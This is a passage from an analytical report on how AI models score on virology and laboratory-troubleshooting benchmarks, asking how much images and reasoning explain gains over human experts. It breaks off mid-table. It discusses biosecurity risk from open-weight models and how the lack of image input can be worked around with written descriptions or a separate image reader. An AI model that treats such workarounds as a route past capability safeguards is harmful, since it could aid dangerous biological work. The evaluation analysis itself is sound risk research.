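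For comparison, the virologists averaged 22.1% on the whole 2025 test, and experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part of the 2026 release. If the 21.1% also held for the 101 text-only questions of 2025, the virologists would have averaged about 23% on image questions, so the two kinds would have been about equally hard for them. This estimate is uncertain because the releases differ and Reflection AI does not say whether the 21.1% comes from the original virologists or a new panel. Each virologist also answered only questions from their own specialities, so some may have seen many more images than others.

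For o3 to score below 23% on image questions, it would have needed about 90% on the text-only ones. That is very unlikely, so o3 almost certainly beat the average virologist on image questions too. GPT-5.5 certainly did, because its image score would be above the virologists' average even if it had answered every text-only question correctly.

The figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are more surprising because it was not a reasoning model, yet in the autumn of 2024 it probably did about as well as the average virologist on image questions, or better. The UK AI Security Institute says models first reached expert level in mid-2025, but its experts scored between 42% and 64%. A model that scored 34% would therefore be ahead of SecureBio's virologists but well behind the Institute's panel.

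### Right answers that don't depend on the picture

A correct answer to an image question is weak evidence that the model used the image, because the text may already describe the result or make it easy to guess.

Exact-match scoring makes blind guessing look harder than it is. In the tomato example, statements A, B and C all depend on whether the control lane contains a band, so a model that has never seen the gel can get all three right by guessing that the control was contaminated. It can also reject statement E whatever the photograph shows.

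We can estimate roughly how far guessing would take o3. Suppose that an image question has five statements and that only one of them depends on the picture. If o3 judged each of the other four correctly 85% of the time, which is about its average over the whole test, and tossed a coin for the last, it would get

$$0.85^4 \times 0.5 \approx 26\%$$

of such questions right without looking at anything. With two statements that depend on separate details of the picture, it would get 15%. The strict minimum of 18% for o3 is therefore compatible with a model that ignored every image. The more realistic range of 38% to 44% is not, unless the pictures were often unnecessary or easy to guess. So either o3 got useful information from many of the pictures, or many of the pictures added little to the text, and the total score can't distinguish between the two.

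The success of the text-only gpt-oss models on OpenAI's 350 virology questions raises the same problem, because OpenAI doesn't explain how it gave them the questions with images. It might have left out the images, replaced them with written descriptions or skipped those questions. If it left out the images, the result would be good evidence that they were often unnecessary, but if it skipped the questions, the result would just be another score on text-only questions.

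The format of the questions may also have made guessing easier. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 all included some variant of the VCT. These variants included a version with a single correct option as well as the usual one with several. Picking one option at random from five succeeds 20% of the time, while guessing whether each of five statements is true or false gets all five right only 3% of the time. If OpenAI's 350 questions had a single correct option, that would help explain both the text-only models' success and the surprisingly high human average of 40%.

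The 2026 revision of the VCT may have dealt with part of this problem. SecureBio described 221 questions in the first release as containing an image, while Reflection AI describes 172 in the new release as requiring one. SecureBio may have dropped some questions with unhelpful pictures and rewritten a few others as text, which would fit the lower count, though neither organisation has given this as the reason. If SecureBio did this, the newer image questions test image reading better than the older ones.

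### Comparing the two kinds of question

Among published evaluations, SecureBio's April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 comes closest to comparing one model's scores on text-only and image questions. It gives the model's score on the full test, 52.0%, and plots scores on the text-only subset in a separate chart. The formula above can be used to calculate an image score from a full-test score and a text-only score. For a given full-test score, each additional ten points on the text-only questions lowers the implied image score by four to five points.

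If GPT-5.5 scored 60% on text questions and 48% on image questions, poor image reading would not necessarily account for the whole 12-point gap, because the two groups of questions cover different topics. A written question can easily be about amounts, timing or the choice of a reagent, while a question with a photograph is more likely to be about how healthy cells look or whether a plate is contaminated. A model might know less about the second group of topics even if it read images perfectly.

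SecureBio's selection of questions could bias the comparison in the other direction. Its web-search filter probably removed more of the easy text questions than of the easy image questions, because a non-expert can type a written question into a search engine but can't easily look up an original photograph. If so, the remaining text-only questions are relatively hard, and a model could do equally well on both groups despite reading images badly.

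Experts scored similarly on the two groups, which is some evidence that neither is much easier overall. However, a virologist recognises dying cells at a glance but may struggle to remember a concentration, and the reverse is likely true of a language model.

We can also compare a model's lead over experts across tests. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on the human pathogens test, 56.2% on molecular biology and 52.0% on the full VCT. These scores are about 34, 23 and 30 points above the expert scores given earlier. The smallest lead was on the molecular biology test, which has no pictures. If images were a serious handicap for GPT-5.5, we would expect its smallest lead to be on the VCT, where more than two-thirds of the questions have a picture. However, the molecular biology test covers routine methods that most biologists use, so its experts may have been harder to beat. The comparison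 is therefore only mild evidence that images no longer held the best models back by the spring of 2026.

Comparing how much scores rise over time on both groups of questions would be more informative than comparing the scores once. If image questions are harder for reasons unrelated to image reading, they should be harder for old and new models alike, so that difference would largely cancel out. A faster rise on image questions would point to better image reading, and equal rises would suggest that something else had improved. SecureBio could make this comparison because its charts show both full and text-only scores for models released at different times. Exact-match scoring would still exaggerate whichever rise started from the higher score.

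Comparisons between models from different reports are less reliable still. Beam scored 52% on 107 written questions from the 2026 release, while GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on all 322 questions of the older one, most of which have pictures. The match is a coincidence and doesn't mean the two models are equally good at virology troubleshooting.

### Whether text-only models carry less risk

A model that can troubleshoot experiments could help people with harmful aims as well as ordinary researchers. Developers of open-weight models take this especially seriously, because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. In August 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether someone else could train the model further to reach the level of biological capability that the company classes as "High", and concluded that they could not. OpenAI listed the model's text-only design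 as one of its limitations, because it "inherently limits applicability in visually-dependent laboratory contexts".

This is literally true, since a model without image input cannot look at a gel. How much protection the lack of image input offers depends on how often people need a model to look at an image and how well words can replace it.

Pictures are probably important in practice. In its article on the VCT, SecureBio writes that young virologists get help from colleagues by showing them pictures of their cells or gels, sharing pages from their notebooks and explaining what they plan to do next. SecureBio built the VCT around visual troubleshooting for this reason. Beginners may also be unable to describe a picture usefully, because they don't know which details are important. Someone who has never seen a contaminated culture might tell the model that the liquid looks fine.

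But open-weight models scored well above specialists on more than 400 text-only questions, mostly about practical laboratory problems. By the earlier calculation, a model that matched Beam's score on the text-only questions but got every image question wrong would still score 20% on the full 2026 test, close to the 22.1% that virologists averaged on the 2025 release.

Users can also work around the missing image input by describing the image in words. Many results are easy to describe, and the first version of the tomato question did this for the bands on the gel. A second model that accepts images could also write the description. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to call tools that developers supply, which could include an image-reading program. Some information would still be lost, especially if the person or program describing the image overlooked a faint smudge or misjudged where a spot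 sat on a plate. The size of the handicap depends on the task and on who or what describes the image.

The VCT does not show how large the handicap is in a working laboratory. More than two-thirds of its original questions have an image because it was designed to test visual troubleshooting, so that share is not an estimate of how often real problems require one. OpenAI's two written tests, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, also deal with failed experiments but have no images. A better estimate would come from recording the problems people run into at the bench and counting how many an expert could solve from a written description alone.

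OpenAI had stronger evidence for its decision than the model's lack of image input. On written tasks that it could attempt, the model scored below the median expert in ProtocolQA and below the 80th-percentile expert in TroubleshootingBench. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as limited, arguing that Beam adds little to what other open-weight models can already do. It did not rely on missing image input. The same reasoning weakens the case for treating text-only models as safer, because people who have a text-only model can usually also get one that reads images.

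## Experiments that remove, swap or describe the image

A model's score on image questions does not show how much the images helped. To find out, researchers can delete the image, swap it for one from another question, or replace it with a written description, leaving the rest of the question unchanged. They can also give the model a separate program that reads images. A search of research preprints found no virology test run with the images withheld, so the evidence comes from chemistry, microscopy, medicine and general biology.

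### Seeing, naming and explaining

Suppose a student wants to grow only bacteria that have taken up a piece of DNA with a gene for resistance to the antibiotic ampicillin. The student spreads harmless laboratory bacteria on a plate containing ampicillin and incubates it over a weekend. Most of the colonies the student then picks die when moved to fresh ampicillin. A photograph of the plate shows a few large colonies, each with a ring of tiny ones around it.

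To explain the failure, a model has to detect that the tiny colonies cluster around the large ones, identify them as satellite colonies, which lack the resistance gene, and work out why they grew. The resistant bacteria release an enzyme that destroys ampicillin nearby, and over a long weekend they destroyed enough of it for bacteria without the gene to survive around them. The student should pick only large colonies and take the plate out sooner.

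Seeing the rings is perception, while naming them and finding the cause are interpretation. A model can fail at either, and both failures lead to similar wrong answers.

| Change to the question | In the plate example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the image | The model reads only about the weekend and the dead colonies | Whether the text is enough |
| Swap the image | The model sees a different plate, perhaps with mould on it | Whether the answer depends on this particular image |
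| Describe the image | "A few large colonies, each surrounded by tiny ones" | Interpretation, without perception |
| Add a separate image reader | A second model looks at the plate and reports back | Whether another model can do the seeing |

### Deleting the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) deleted the images from MicroVQA, a set of 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. The questions cover what an image shows, what might explain it and which experiment to do next, so part of the test resembles troubleshooting.

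| Model | With images | Without images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 17.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 18.6 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 36.7 points |

On questions with five options, GPT-5.1 scored about 24 points above chance from the text alone, and adding the images raised its score by another 18. If the text of the VCT's image questions contains as many clues, o3 could have answered many of them correctly without using the images.

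Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro are a rare case of an older and a newer model both tested with and without images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with images but 13 points lower without them, and the effect of the images roughly doubled. The same pattern appeared on two other tests, one medical and one covering many academic subjects. Gemini 3 Pro is unlikely to have known less than its predecessor about all these subjects, but it may have been more inclined to notice that the image was missing and decline to answer. That would make the images look more useful than they were, so better use of images may explain only part of the gain, rather than all of it as it would if the scores are taken at face value.

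The wording of the prompt also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues asked about images without supplying them or saying they were missing, models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5.1 scored lower when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they said nothing. Testers who give this warning will therefore measure a larger benefit from images than testers who don't.

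Asadi and colleagues also removed every MicroVQA question that any of the three models had answered correctly without its image. On the 240 questions left, the models scored 15% to 23% with images, about the same as random guessing. The filter exaggerates how little the models could use the images, because it keeps questions whose text points towards a wrong answer, along with any that are exceptionally hard or have a mistake in the answer key.

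Models can also ignore an image they are given. *M2-Verify* (Ansari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether a scientific figure and its caption supported a claim. One figure showed a speech-recognition system with twelve processing blocks, but a model described six. Six is the number in the best-known design of this type, so the model probably answered from memory. Ansari and colleagues call this "visual bypassing" and report that it is frequent, but they give examples and no count.

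They also tested two small models, GPT-4o mini from 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B from early 2025, with the figures removed. Their scoring gives equal weight to claims that the evidence supports and claims that it refutes. On medical claims, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 73.0% to 56.4%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's fell only from 70.4% to 68.1%. On claims from other sciences, GPT-4o mini lost 13 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 16.

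Qwen2.5-VL-7B's small loss on medical claims is surprising because Ansari and colleagues had discarded claims that a model could check from the caption alone. They used a different model for this filter, and evidently one model can sometimes infer things from the text that another cannot. Models might likewise be able to answer some test questions from the text alone, even if the question writers believe an image is required. Both models are older than o3, so their losses are a poor guide to how much the best models of 2026 would lose.

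### Swapping the image

If a tester swaps the image instead of deleting it, the model still receives an image and cannot correctly report that one is missing. *LabOPBench* includes a test of this kind. Twenty-two people with bench experience wrote its questions from real laboratory records. Each question gives background and asks for a written judgement about evidence such as a photograph, an instrument reading or a chromatography plate. Two AI models grade every answer from 0 to 3 against criteria specific to the question, and the scores below are percentages of the maximum.

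The researchers swapped the images in 100 questions on organic synthesis, 30 of them about thin-layer chromatography. They replaced each question's images with the same number of images from other questions in the same subcategory, so a chromatography question usually still showed a chromatography plate. They kept the text and grading criteria the same, and replaced the file names with neutral labels because the original names could have revealed the swap.

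| Model | Right images | Swapped images | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.7% | 22.7% | 21.0 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 19.5% | 24.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.0% | 17.2% | 21.8 points |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 39.0% | 19.4% | 19.6 points |
| MiniMax-M3 | 37.8% | 19.8% | 18.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 35.4% | 20.6% | 14.8 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 34.5% | 21.6% | 12.9 points |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 26.9% | 13.9% | 13.0 points |
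| Average | 37.5% | 19.3% | 18.2 points |

With the right images, the two best models scored within about two percentage points of the 45.9% average of five PhD participants. Every model given the wrong images scored well below the 31.0% average of five undergraduates who had the right images.

The models' scores also moved closer together when the images were swapped. GPT-5.5 beat Grok 4.3 by 9 points with the right images but trailed it by 2 with the wrong ones. If GPT-5.5 had led because it inferred more from the text, it should have kept some of that lead after the swap. It probably made better use of the images, either by reading them more accurately or by knowing more about what they meant. The swap cannot show which, because neither ability helps with the wrong image.

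The drops probably overstate how much the images help, since a wrong image can mislead a model. In the plate example, a model that uses the image of a mouldy plate will give mould as the cause, whereas a model with no image might have guessed the right answer. If a model scores 43% with the right images, 30% with none and 20% with the wrong ones, the right images add 13 points, but swapping them lowers the score by 23. *LabOPBench* reports no run with the images deleted, so nobody can say how much of the 18-point average drop comes from wrong images misleading the models. Wrong images also do more harm to a model that relies on images more, which could explain part of the difference between GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3.

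Some swaps may instead have made the test understate how much the model relies on the image. For example, if two chromatography plates show the same fault, exchanging them still shows the model that fault.

Two experts looked for errors in the imperfect answers that the three best models gave when they had the right images. Misread evidence made up 40.0% of the errors they identified, and conclusions that conflicted with the evidence made up 35.8%, so perception and interpretation seem to have caused similar numbers of these errors. The true balance could be different, because the experts identified an error in only 159 of the 266 imperfect answers.

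### Describing the image in words

When a written description replaces the image, the model no longer has to identify what the image shows. If the description contains everything needed to answer the question and the model still fails, the error is in how it interprets that information.

In *ChemArgus*, Guo, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of all the images in a set of competition-level chemistry problems, covering what a competent reader would take from each one. They then tested models with the images, with only the descriptions, or with access to Qwen3-VL, a separate model that reads images and responds in text. The table gives the percentage of available marks that each model earned when it answered whole problems in one go.

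| Model | Images | Descriptions | Separate reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 61.5% | 46.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.5% | 46.5% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.8% | 33.4% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 29.3% | 36.0% | 27.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 27.5% | 34.5% | 32.3% |
| MiniMax M3 | 27.3% | 26.2% | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.2% | 29.8% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 23.5% | 52.0% |

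Expert descriptions of the images raised the average score of the seven models tested with images from 34.8% to 38.3%. Four models gained between 6.5 and 7.7 points, and the other three lost up to 2 points. Even with the descriptions, the models missed more than 60% of the marks on average, so most of the difficulty was in the chemistry rather than in reading the images.

Guo and colleagues attribute the split to how well each model interprets images. In their account, descriptions help models that interpret images poorly, while models that interpret them well do better with the images themselves. Claude Opus 5 doesn't fit this explanation, because it had the highest score with images and also gained the most from descriptions. MiniMax M3 doesn't fit either, because it did poorly with images and slightly worse with descriptions.

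The effect also depends on how the model works through a problem. In another version of the test, Guo and colleagues asked one part at a time and supplied the correct answer to the previous part. Claude Opus 5 then did better with images (64.9%) than with descriptions (61.7%), while GPT-5.6 Sol still did about 6 points better with descriptions. Such a large reversal in the best model is a reason to be wary of treating any single gap as a measure of how well it reads images.

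Replacing an image with a description can make perception look like a bigger or smaller obstacle than it is. Whoever writes the description has to decide which details matter, and that is already part of interpretation. Someone who mentions "satellite colonies" on the student's plate has named the problem, and even someone who mentions the rings has picked out the crucial feature. This help with interpretation makes perception look like a bigger obstacle. But a description can also leave out something useful, which makes perception look like a smaller obstacle and may be why some models did slightly better with the images.

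### Giving the model a separate image reader

A separate image-reading model, such as Qwen3-VL, has to pick out the important details without an expert's help. The seven models that can read images averaged 32.4% when they used Qwen3-VL, about 6 points lower than with expert descriptions and 2 points lower than when they read the images themselves. The main model controls when to call Qwen3-VL, so a low score may mean that Qwen3-VL misread the image or that the main model sent it the wrong queries.

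The other two models, which Guo and colleagues tested only through text, did much better with the reader than with the descriptions. GLM-5.2 gained 28.5 points, which gave it the highest score of any model with the reader. This is odd because the descriptions were supposed to contain everything relevant. Guo and colleagues do not explain it. Qwen3-VL may have solved some of the chemistry as well as reading the images, but then the other models should have benefited too. Something may also have gone wrong in GLM-5.2's run with descriptions, where its 23.5% was the lowest of the nine scores.

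Apart from those for GLM-5.2, the results support the idea that people could use a text-only model in the laboratory if another model described their pictures. Most models scored nearly as well with Qwen3-VL's descriptions as when they read the images themselves, although Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 15 points lower and Claude Opus 5 scored 8 points lower.

### Gels, plates and figures in biology

Researchers can also separate perception from interpretation by keeping the image and making it easier to inspect. *VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) did this with 161 tasks about images that biologists use at work, including gels, agar plates and photographs of cells. The best models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered only 26.5% correctly when given the images directly.

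Lau and colleagues then let the models write code to crop, enlarge and measure the images. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 24.4% to 65.8%, Kimi K3's from 20.9% to 64.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 26.5% to 49.1%. The tools contained no biology, so the models must already have known much of what the tasks required. Lau and colleagues use "perception gap" for the part of the shortfall that the tools removed and "interpretation gap" for the part that remained.

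Some of the gain with tools may have come from thinking for longer, because the models produced between 10 and 432 times as much text per attempt as they did without tools. Code also helps with arithmetic, but this probably matters less, because calculation errors made up no more than 11% of any model's mistakes without tools. At least 83% of each model's mistakes involved reading the image, such as miscounting cells or picking the wrong lane of a gel.

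This seems to contradict *ChemArgus*, where problems with perception hurt the models' performance very little, but the tasks are different. VIALS often requires precise measurement. In one task, the model has to rank bands by strength when two of them differ by 5%, and in another, GPT-5.6 Sol counted five cells where there were six. Troubleshooting a failed experiment often requires only much simpler observations, such as whether the control lane has a band. A model could do badly on VIALS and still perceive enough to answer many of the VCT's questions.

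Some researchers try to separate the two kinds of error by reading the model's chain of thought. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Microscopic Plant Image Understanding* (2026) gives two examples from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one, the model wrongly described a stain as blue, which led it to name the wrong dye. In the other, it correctly described oval spores but identified them as worm eggs. These explanations are plausible, but models also write detailed descriptions of images they never received, so a chain of thought is weak evidence of what a model detected in an image.

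The original LAB-Bench gave models a figure from a biology paper and a list of possible answers. For LABBench2's figure questions, Laurent and colleagues dropped the list and told question writers that the answer should appear only in the figure. Models did best when given the figure alone, worse when given the full paper, and worst when they had to find the paper themselves. Scores on this last version therefore depend heavily on searching and are a poor measure of how well models read images.

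*BioMedArena* (2026) comes closer to withholding the figures. It gave six Gemini and Claude models text-only research tools. The models averaged about 26% on LABBench2's figure questions with the tools and about 13% without them. On questions about the text of papers, patents and clinical trials, they scored between 75% and 93% even without the tools. GPT-5.1 scored 44% on MicroVQA without any images, but MicroVQA is multiple-choice, which gives the model more information, and its questions rely less on reading values from a chart.

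### How far the chemistry results apply to virology

All eight models in *LabOPBench* lost more than a third of their score when the images were wrong. Models that depend this much on photographs and chromatography plates are unlikely to ignore photographs of cells, so the leading models of 2026 almost certainly use the pictures in at least some virology questions.

The contribution of the pictures is harder to predict. The VCT lists possible answers, which give clues that an open question does not, so deleting its images might lower scores less than it would in *LabOPBench*. But exact-match scoring tends to make the drop larger, because a model that gets one statement about the picture wrong gets no credit for the question.

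The images also differ. Chemists draw molecules and label spectra in standard ways, and an expert can describe most of what matters in words. Photographs of cells are harder to describe, because the important feature may be a slight change in shape or density. In VIALS, the best score for counting cells and colonies was 21.7%, compared with 30.4% for gels and blots. Perception therefore probably matters more in virology than the three or four points in *ChemArgus* suggest, and even more when a novice takes the photograph.

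Interpretation probably transfers better between the two fields. According to *A Pathway to General-Purpose Scientific AI* (2026), models tested on chemistry and materials science were good at recognising laboratory equipment but much worse at combining images with text and at multi-step reasoning. Finding out why an experiment failed requires both of these weaker skills, whether the image shows a chromatography plate or a dish of cells.

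The chemistry experiments don't explain why models improved in 2024 and 2025, because they tested only models from 2026. The UK AI Security Institute has reported when models improved on photographs of laboratory work, but it has not published a comparison with and without the photographs. To find out whether images explain the improvement in virology, someone would have to give the VCT's 172 image questions to an old model and a new one, with and without the images. If deleting the images changed the result on about 50 questions, chance could account for a difference of up to about 8 points between a model's two scores. The test would clearly show an effect as large as the one in *LabOPBench*, but it would need many more questions to detect one as small as the average in *ChemArgus*.

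## Tests with reasoning turned on, off, up or down

The models in Reflection AI's tests beat experts on written troubleshooting questions without image input or web search, which leaves reasoning and knowledge from training as the remaining explanations. Testers can separate these two by giving one model the same questions with its reasoning turned on and then off. When they did this with laboratory protocols, reasoning helped a great deal on one test and hardly at all on another.

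### Three meanings of "reasoning"

"Reasoning" can refer to a prompt, a kind of training or an amount of thinking time. The prompt is an instruction such as "think step by step", which makes a model write out some working before its answer. Any chat model can follow it, including those that predate reasoning models. The training is the reinforcement learning that sets reasoning models apart, and it teaches habits such as testing a guess and going back after a mistake. Thinking time is how long a trained model works on a question.

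In the tomato example, a chat model that answers at once might tick A, B and E, because more DNA often fixes a weak PCR. With a step-by-step prompt, it would write a line about each statement and might notice that the control tube had no leaf DNA to increase. A reasoning model would probably check this without the prompt. With more thinking time, it might also work out that fresh water would help find the source of the problem, and add C.

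| Comparison | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| One model with and without a step-by-step prompt | The instruction | The model |
| One model with thinking on and off, or at two effort settings | Thinking time | Training |
| A chat model and a reasoning model built on the same base | Later training and thinking time | Most of the knowledge from early training |
| Two unrelated models | Almost everything | The questions |

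None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning training. That would require comparing a chat model with a reasoning model built on the same base, with both thinking for the same length of time. Turning thinking off in the reasoning model comes close, but the model can still do some reasoning in its visible answer.

### One model with thinking on and off

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives results for three models that can answer with or without thinking first. They are Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open-weight models from Alibaba, Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-8B.

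The models were tested on ProtocolQA in its original multiple-choice form and on BioLP-Bench, a set of 800 cases made from common laboratory protocols. Each BioLP-Bench case contains a deliberate mistake that would ruin the experiment, and the model has to find it and ignore harmless changes. Another AI model grades the open-ended answers. For comparison, the table includes WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that mainly test factual knowledge of biology.

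| Model | ProtocolQA, off → on | BioLP-Bench, off → on | WMDP-Bio, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.0% → 73.2% | 28.0% → 30.3% | 86.3% → 87.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% → 63.0% | 15.4% → 18.9% | 82.9% → 83.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% → 52.8% | 9.1% → 12.2% | 77.0% → 78.6% |
| Human experts | 79.0% | 38.4% | 60.5% |

Thinking added between 10 and 23 points on ProtocolQA, but less than 4 on BioLP-Bench and less than 2 on WMDP-Bio. The models had less room to improve on WMDP-Bio, so it is fairer to ask what share of each model's errors disappeared when it could think:

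$$\text{share of errors removed} = \frac{\text{score on} - \text{score off}}{100 - \text{score off}}$$

On ProtocolQA, thinking removed 28% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's errors, 31% of Qwen3-32B's and 33% of Qwen3-8B's, which are similar shares for models of such different strength. It removed only 3% to 4% of errors on BioLP-Bench and 3% to 7% on WMDP-Bio. By this measure, thinking helped about as little with finding a planted mistake in a protocol, the BioLP-Bench task, as with recalling facts, which WMDP-Bio tests.

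The form of the questions may explain this. A ProtocolQA question describes a failed result and lists possible remedies, so a model can work out whether each remedy would have prevented the failure. BioLP-Bench provides neither a failed result nor a list of remedies. For example, if a PCR protocol sets the copying step at 37°C instead of the usual 72°C, a model that remembers the usual temperature will spot the mistake quickly, but one that doesn't is unlikely to find it by thinking for longer.

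Qwen3-8B is the clearest case of a model that needed thinking to use what it had learned in training. It answered less than 30% of the questions correctly without thinking and more than half with thinking, although its training was the same in both tests. Guessing would score 20% if the questions had five options, as one of the published examples does.

The researchers ran each of these tests only once. ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain comes to 11 more correct answers, which on its own could be luck. The Qwen models gained 18 and 25 answers, which is unlikely to be luck. On BioLP-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain of 2.3 points could also be luck. But all three models improved on that test, so thinking probably helps a little there.

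The researchers also limited non-reasoning models to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, but set no limit for reasoning models. This probably made little difference, since few answers to such questions need that many words.

### From one model generation to the next

Testing a model with reasoning on and off shows how much reasoning affects that model's score. Adding an older model from the same developer helps explain progress between models, and the same results include two such comparisons. Qwen3-32B can be compared with Qwen2.5-32B, an earlier model of the same size with no thinking mode. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers ran with thinking off, can be compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released about three months earlier.

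| Change | ProtocolQA | BioLP-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen3-32B, thinking off | +10.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking turned on | +16.7 points | +3.5 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | +0.9 points | +16.6 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking turned on | +10.2 points | +2.3 points |

Qwen3-32B with thinking scored 27 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B on ProtocolQA, and thinking accounts for about three-fifths of that gain. On BioLP-Bench it scored 11 points higher, and thinking accounts for only a third of the gain. The two benchmarks differ even more for the Claude models. Without thinking, Claude Sonnet 4 scored hardly any higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ProtocolQA, but almost 17 points higher on BioLP-Bench, which is seven times what thinking had added for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

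With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6% on BioLP-Bench, above the experts' 38.4% and almost level with the 45.1% that OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored at high effort. A model can therefore beat people at this kind of troubleshooting without a long chain of thought, though the experts needed only a bachelor's degree and some hands-on experience to qualify.

BioLP-Bench had been public since 2024, so its questions could have been in Claude Sonnet 4's training data and raised its score. But ProtocolQA had been public for as long, and the model's score on that test barely changed. Leaked questions would explain the gain only if they had leaked from BioLP-Bench but not from ProtocolQA.

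Some of this gain may come from reinforcement learning rather than knowledge. Anthropic may have given Claude Sonnet 4 more of this training, and a model keeps its benefits when thinking is off. Two other pairs of models suggest that these benefits could be large. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 outscored its chat model V3 by 28.8 points on ProtocolQA and 9.5 on BioLP-Bench. Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B outscored Qwen2.5-32B, which was built on the same base, by 21.3 and 13.6 points on the same two tests.

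On BioLP-Bench, these gains are three to six times what thinking alone added in models that can turn it on and off. If thinking time also added only about 3 points for R1 and QwQ-32B, the other 6 to 11 points came from their later training. That training might have taught them to check a protocol line by line, or the developers might have added more scientific text at the same time, but the scores don't show which.

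*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* concludes that reasoning consistently improves biological problem-solving. That fairly summarizes the ProtocolQA results, but on BioLP-Bench most of the improvement appeared without reasoning. Newer reasoning models also don't always score higher on BioLP-Bench than their predecessors. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), Grok 4 scored 47% and its successor, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 37%.

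### Four open-weight models on the VCT

The available evidence for the VCT itself is weaker because it compares unrelated models. In May 2026 Meta published results for four open-weight models on the 101 text-only questions of the 2025 release. Meta's Code World Model and gpt-oss-120b reason before they answer, while Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder don't write a long chain of thought. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

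| Model | VCT, text-only | BioLP-Bench | Protocol steps | WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 40.7% ± 8.3 | 25.0% ± 3.1 | 50.3% ± 4.8 | 86.3% ± 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.3% ± 7.4 | 15.9% ± 2.6 | 46.0% ± 4.8 | 86.4% ± 1.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 25.7% ± 8.0 | 12.5% ± 2.3 | 51.0% ± 4.7 | 83.2% ± 2.0 |
| Code World Model | 23.8% ± 6.2 | 17.7% ± 2.7 | 43.6% ± 4.7 | 78.1% ± 2.3 |

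Experts scored 22% on the VCT questions. Only gpt-oss-120b scored clearly higher, since the intervals of the other three models all include 22%.

Reasoning models came both first and last on the VCT, so the ability to reason was evidently not enough to do well. Code World Model, which came last, was designed by Meta to write and reason about computer code. It has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), which makes it much smaller than the others, and it also had the lowest score on WMDP-Bio. It most likely did poorly on the VCT because it knows less biology. Its results on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and human pathogens fit this explanation, since it came last again and roughly matched the experts.

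The evidence that reasoning helps comes from comparing gpt-oss-120b with Llama 4 Maverick. They were level on WMDP-Bio, but gpt-oss-120b led by 13 points on the VCT and 9 on BioLP-Bench. Their VCT intervals overlap slightly, but both models answered the same questions, so the 13-point gap is unlikely to be chance. If the models knew equally much biology, reasoning is a natural explanation for the lead.

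Models with equal scores on WMDP-Bio can differ in practical knowledge. In the 2025 results, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were less than a point apart on WMDP-Bio without reasoning, but 13 points apart on BioLP-Bench. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b may differ in the same way. Meta ran gpt-oss-120b only at high effort, although the model has lower settings. Running the same questions at a lower setting would have shown how much of its lead depended on reasoning time.

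Code World Model did better on BioLP-Bench, where the two reasoning models took the top two places. It beat Qwen3-Coder by 5 points despite being much smaller and scoring lower on WMDP-Bio. This fits the idea that training for reasoning, even on computer code, helps a model check a protocol for mistakes.

The lead of gpt-oss-120b disappeared on Meta's own test of protocol steps, which has 400 multiple-choice questions about 60 protocols for low-risk organisms. The model has to predict the next step, correct the order of steps or identify a missing one. Someone who has read many protocols may recognise what normally comes next without working it out, so reasoning may add little.

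The scoring rule also makes the contrast between the tests look larger than it is. The VCT uses exact-match scoring, so a model must judge every statement in a question correctly, while the protocol test has one right option per question. With five independent statements per VCT question, scores of 40.7% and 27.3% correspond to 84% and 77% of statements judged correctly. The lead over Llama 4 Maverick shrinks from 13 points to about 6, not far from the 4 points on the protocol test. But the scoring rule can't explain why Qwen3-Coder caught up.

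### Prompts and effort settings

Meta also tried six system prompts on Code World Model. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. The default prompt tells the model to reason in a marked-off section before it responds. The table compares this default with no system prompt and with a single sentence that tells the model to work step by step.

| System prompt | VCT, text-only | Molecular biology | Human pathogens | ProtocolQA |
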